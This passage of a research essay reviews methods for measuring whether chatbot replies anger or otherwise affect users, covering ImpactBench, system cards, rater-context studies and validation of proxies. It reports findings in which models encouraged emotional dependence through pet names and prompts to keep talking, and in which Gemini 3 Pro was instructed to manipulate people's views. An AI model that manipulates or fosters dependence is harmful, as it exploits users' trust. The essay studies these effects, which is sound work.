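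The average result is weaker evidence of a difference between models and people than Ho and colleagues suggest. They compare the models with people in a 2008 experiment on happy and sad moods, not anger. In the online experiment with 7,000 people, emotional film clips didn't change risk-taking either, so the models might resemble people here. There were also only 18 model runs per condition, so an effect would have to be about d = 0.95 for a comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is more than five times the pooled effect of anger on people in the balloon experiments.

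So the study leaves no reason to assume that simulated users gamble like angry people, though it doesn't establish that they gamble differently. A more basic obstacle is that nobody can compare a simulated user's response to anger with a human's until someone has measured the human response properly.

### Telling the rater who the user is

Most graders see a reply but know nothing about the person who will read it. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters. They put ordinary questions about health and money to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another OpenAI model, o3, then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a user with a specific profile. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice had written the profiles, which described users with low, medium and high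 vulnerability based on things like debt, isolation and chronic illness.

The rater scored the same answers with and without knowing the user's circumstances. For highly vulnerable users, the average rating fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the rater knew their circumstances. For users with low vulnerability, it stayed the same or rose slightly.

Mentioning users' circumstances in their questions did not close the gap. In a second experiment, the researchers added up to five personal details to each question. They tried the details that users said they would be most likely to give and the details that professionals thought most relevant to safety, but the gap did not close with either set.

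A language model produced all the ratings, and Kempermann and colleagues acknowledge that they did not formally validate them against human ratings. A model that reads a list of someone's misfortunes may score any answer lower. The researchers could test for this by giving it a profile with misfortunes unrelated to the question. The ratings also cover only whether the advice is safe to follow, so they don't measure how users feel when they read it.

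The method would suit anger well, though, because anger depends so much on what has already happened to the user. "Please see our refund policy" looks harmless on its own, but a rater who knows that the customer has read the policy, quoted it and already received the same sentence twice might predict the customer's reaction more accurately.

### ImpactBench and system cards

MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* is the broadest attempt to score models' influence on people. Of its 809 metrics, 460 describe desirable behaviours and 349 describe undesirable ones. Each metric has six scenarios, made by adapting three situations for both a teenager and an adult. Testing ten models therefore takes 48,540 conversations. In each conversation, a simulated user pressures the model and a judge decides whether the behaviour appeared.

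Models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of tests and avoided the undesirable ones in 53.1%. They did especially badly on behaviours that may encourage emotional dependence. They avoided inviting the user to keep talking in only 1.7% of the relevant tests, and avoided pet names and endearments in 13.3%. The tests deliberately put models under pressure, so the results don't show how often models behave this way in ordinary conversations. None of the headline findings concerns anger.

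The MIT Media Lab team checked its methods more thoroughly than most. Its own experts agreed with the judge in 80.5% of assessments, and the majority view of an outside panel matched the judge in 83.3% of cases, although the panel's members barely agreed with one another on some metrics. These checks all test whether the judge labelled the conversation correctly. The team acknowledges that its metrics are proxies, and that passing a test of supporting users' independence doesn't show that a model makes anyone more independent. The platform summarises each model in an "AI Nutrition Label", an apt name because a food label lists what is in the food but not how it affects the person who eats it.

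Developers' system cards have the same gap, because their tests of emotional reliance and self-harm grade only the model's replies. Some of these tests do show when in a conversation a model starts to fail. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) describes results OpenAI published in October 2025 for self-harm conversations of up to 40 turns. An older version of GPT-5 gave fewer good replies as the conversation got longer, while a newer version stayed fairly steady. Anthropic's December 2025 figures were overall rates, which would hide such a decline.

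Morrin, who works in psychiatry, argues that even a perfect analysis of a transcript would miss the person's mental state. An agitated person and a calm one can write similar messages, and the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say the least. Morrin proposes asking people after a short conversation how certain they feel, how agitated they are and how strongly they want to continue, then following up on their sleep and behaviour. Adding a question about anger would take a few seconds.

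### What would validate a proxy

To validate a proxy for anger, researchers would score several models with it, then randomly assign people to talk to those models and measure how angry they become. The scores should predict which models make people angrier and by how much. They must do so for models the researchers did not use to build the proxy, since a proxy trained on three companies' models may have learned those models' phrasing.

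No known study has done this for anger. Two have done something similar for other effects, with opposite results.

*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) introduced a benchmark that counts human-like behaviours, such as claiming to have feelings, in conversations with a simulated user. To check it, the researchers had 1,101 people chat for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro. People rated the version that scored high on the benchmark as more human, at an average of 4 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for the version that scored low. The benchmark therefore correctly predicted, using only simulated users, which version real people would find more human. But the researchers had instructed the two versions to behave very differently, so it remains unclear whether the benchmark could rank ordinary models, which differ much less.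 The ratings also measure how people perceived the model rather than how it affected their emotions.

The proxy performed poorly in the larger test. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro the goal of changing people's views about public policies, investments or food supplements. For one group, they also told the model to use manipulative techniques, while for another they gave no such instruction. A third group read cards with arguments for one side.

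In the policy conversations, an automated judge looked for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear and guilt. They appeared in 30.3% of replies when the researchers told the model to use them and 8.8% when they didn't. Both versions were more persuasive than the cards on most measures, but they did not differ significantly from each other, which suggests that counting cues is a poor proxy for influence. In the investment task, the version told to manipulate strengthened existing views in more people, but the researchers had not counted cues there.

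The individual cues were just as hard to interpret. People's beliefs and behaviour changed less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, while their beliefs changed more in conversations where it disparaged other people. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of comparisons. Still, a developer who counted appeals to fear as a measure of influence would have expected the wrong result. The model also used more cues with simulated users, so a test without people would have overestimated how often it used them with real people.

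Akbulut and colleagues showed that a company can test a leading model on thousands of people and publish the results, as Google did in the model card for Gemini 3 Pro. They did not measure emotions, but in their investment task people chose between a stable fund and a risky one and could stake a real bonus on their choice. Adding a few questions about anger, and a choice that the chatbot had not discussed, would test whether the chatbot's replies make people angry and whether that anger changes the risks they take.

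As a small first check that needs no new participants, researchers could use a detector of infuriating replies to score the 316 messages from Cox and colleagues' experiment, as long as none of those messages were used to build it. The detector should rate the direct and hesitant messages as more infuriating than the polite ones. If it didn't, there would be little point in going further. Researchers would still need to test a successful detector on replies from many models, since GPT-4o wrote all 316 messages.

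The number of models matters as much as the number of people. If researchers test ten models and find a correlation of 0.6 between the proxy and the measured effect on anger, the 95% interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.89, so the proxy might be excellent or useless. With 30 models and the same correlation, the interval runs from 0.31 to 0.79. Random error in the human results also lowers the observed correlation. If the models' true effects on anger have a standard deviation of 0.1 in units of d, and 500 people talk to each model, a true correlation of 0.8 will be measured as about 0.73 on average. At that rate, testing 30 models would take 15,000 people, about one and a half times as many as Akbulut and colleagues recruited.

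A high correlation wouldn't be enough, because a proxy can rank models correctly and still be wrong about the size of the effect. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) compares simulated participants with real ones across 15 studies. Its checks would work here too. They include the average error in d, how often the simulated and human effects have the same sign, and how well the spread of responses matches.

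The proxy should also predict anger better than simpler measures such as toxicity scores or reply length. If those worked equally well, the new detector would be unnecessary. That result would also undermine the third premise in the case for separate tests, that scores based on content don't track emotional changes. A successful detector would partly undermine the premise too, because it would itself score content. The premise would then hold for today's toxicity scores but not for text analysis in general, and developers could do most of their testing without people.

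Evaluators who use a detector would still need to measure people sometimes. Models trained to get a low score may avoid the phrases the detector recognises but irritate users in some other way, so a detector validated on this year's models would need to be checked again on next year's.

### A scorecard with separate columns

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly on pass or fail rates. They describe many scores as proxies of proxies, because a benchmark reduces safety to a set of prompts and then reduces the replies to a number. They point out that when a toxicity score falls from 0.48 to 0.23, users' exposure to harm has not necessarily halved, because nobody has established how the score relates to that exposure.

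A developer can avoid some of this confusion by reporting the text, the prediction and the measurement separately. The scorecard below uses invented figures for two customer-service models that refuse a refund.

| What the test covers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| **Toxicity:** replies that a classifier flags | 2 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 |
| **Predicted upset:** replies that a detector expects to anger the user | 40 in 1,000 | 15 in 1,000 |
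| **Measured effect** on anger, from 0 to 100, compared with a neutral refusal that gives the same facts | +6 (4 to 8) | Not measured |
| **Measured effect** on the share of users whose anger passes 70 | +3 percentage points (1 to 5) | Not measured |
| **Measured effect** on a later, unrelated gamble (d) | 0.02 (−0.08 to 0.12) | Not measured |

The ranges are 95% intervals and assume about 770 people in each group. Model A makes customers angrier, but there is no sign that it changes how they gamble. Model B's effect on customers is unknown. Its low predicted score is a reason to test Model A first, but it shouldn't be used to fill the empty cells.

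The table has no total, because a total would let a low toxicity score offset a high score for anger. Separate lines also make it possible to find the detector's mistakes. If a model has a low predicted score but angers people in the experiment, researchers can study the replies that angered them to learn what the detector missed. Reiter's proposed benchmark for emotional upset and the emotional changes that SafetyAnalyst predicts would both belong on the second line.

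Each measured figure should come with the model version, the date, what the model was compared with, and a description of the people tested. Changing a chatbot's system prompt can alter its manner as much as changing the model can, so the figure should expire when either changes. Reports should list results for vulnerable users separately.

A scorecard of this kind gives rates, but the number of people affected also depends on how many use the model and how often the situation arises. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with scenarios about teenagers who have attempted suicide. A GPT-5.6 model and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time. After accounting for the severity of the failures and how many teenagers use each service, the researchers estimated that the potential harm from the GPT model was about 14 times higher. Their estimate rests on rough assumptions about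 how teenagers use chatbots. For anger, a developer could take the number of customers who ask for refunds from its own records and multiply it by the measured 3 percentage points. Multiplying it by the 40 in 1,000 that a detector predicts would give an equally precise-looking number, but without evidence that those customers were angry.
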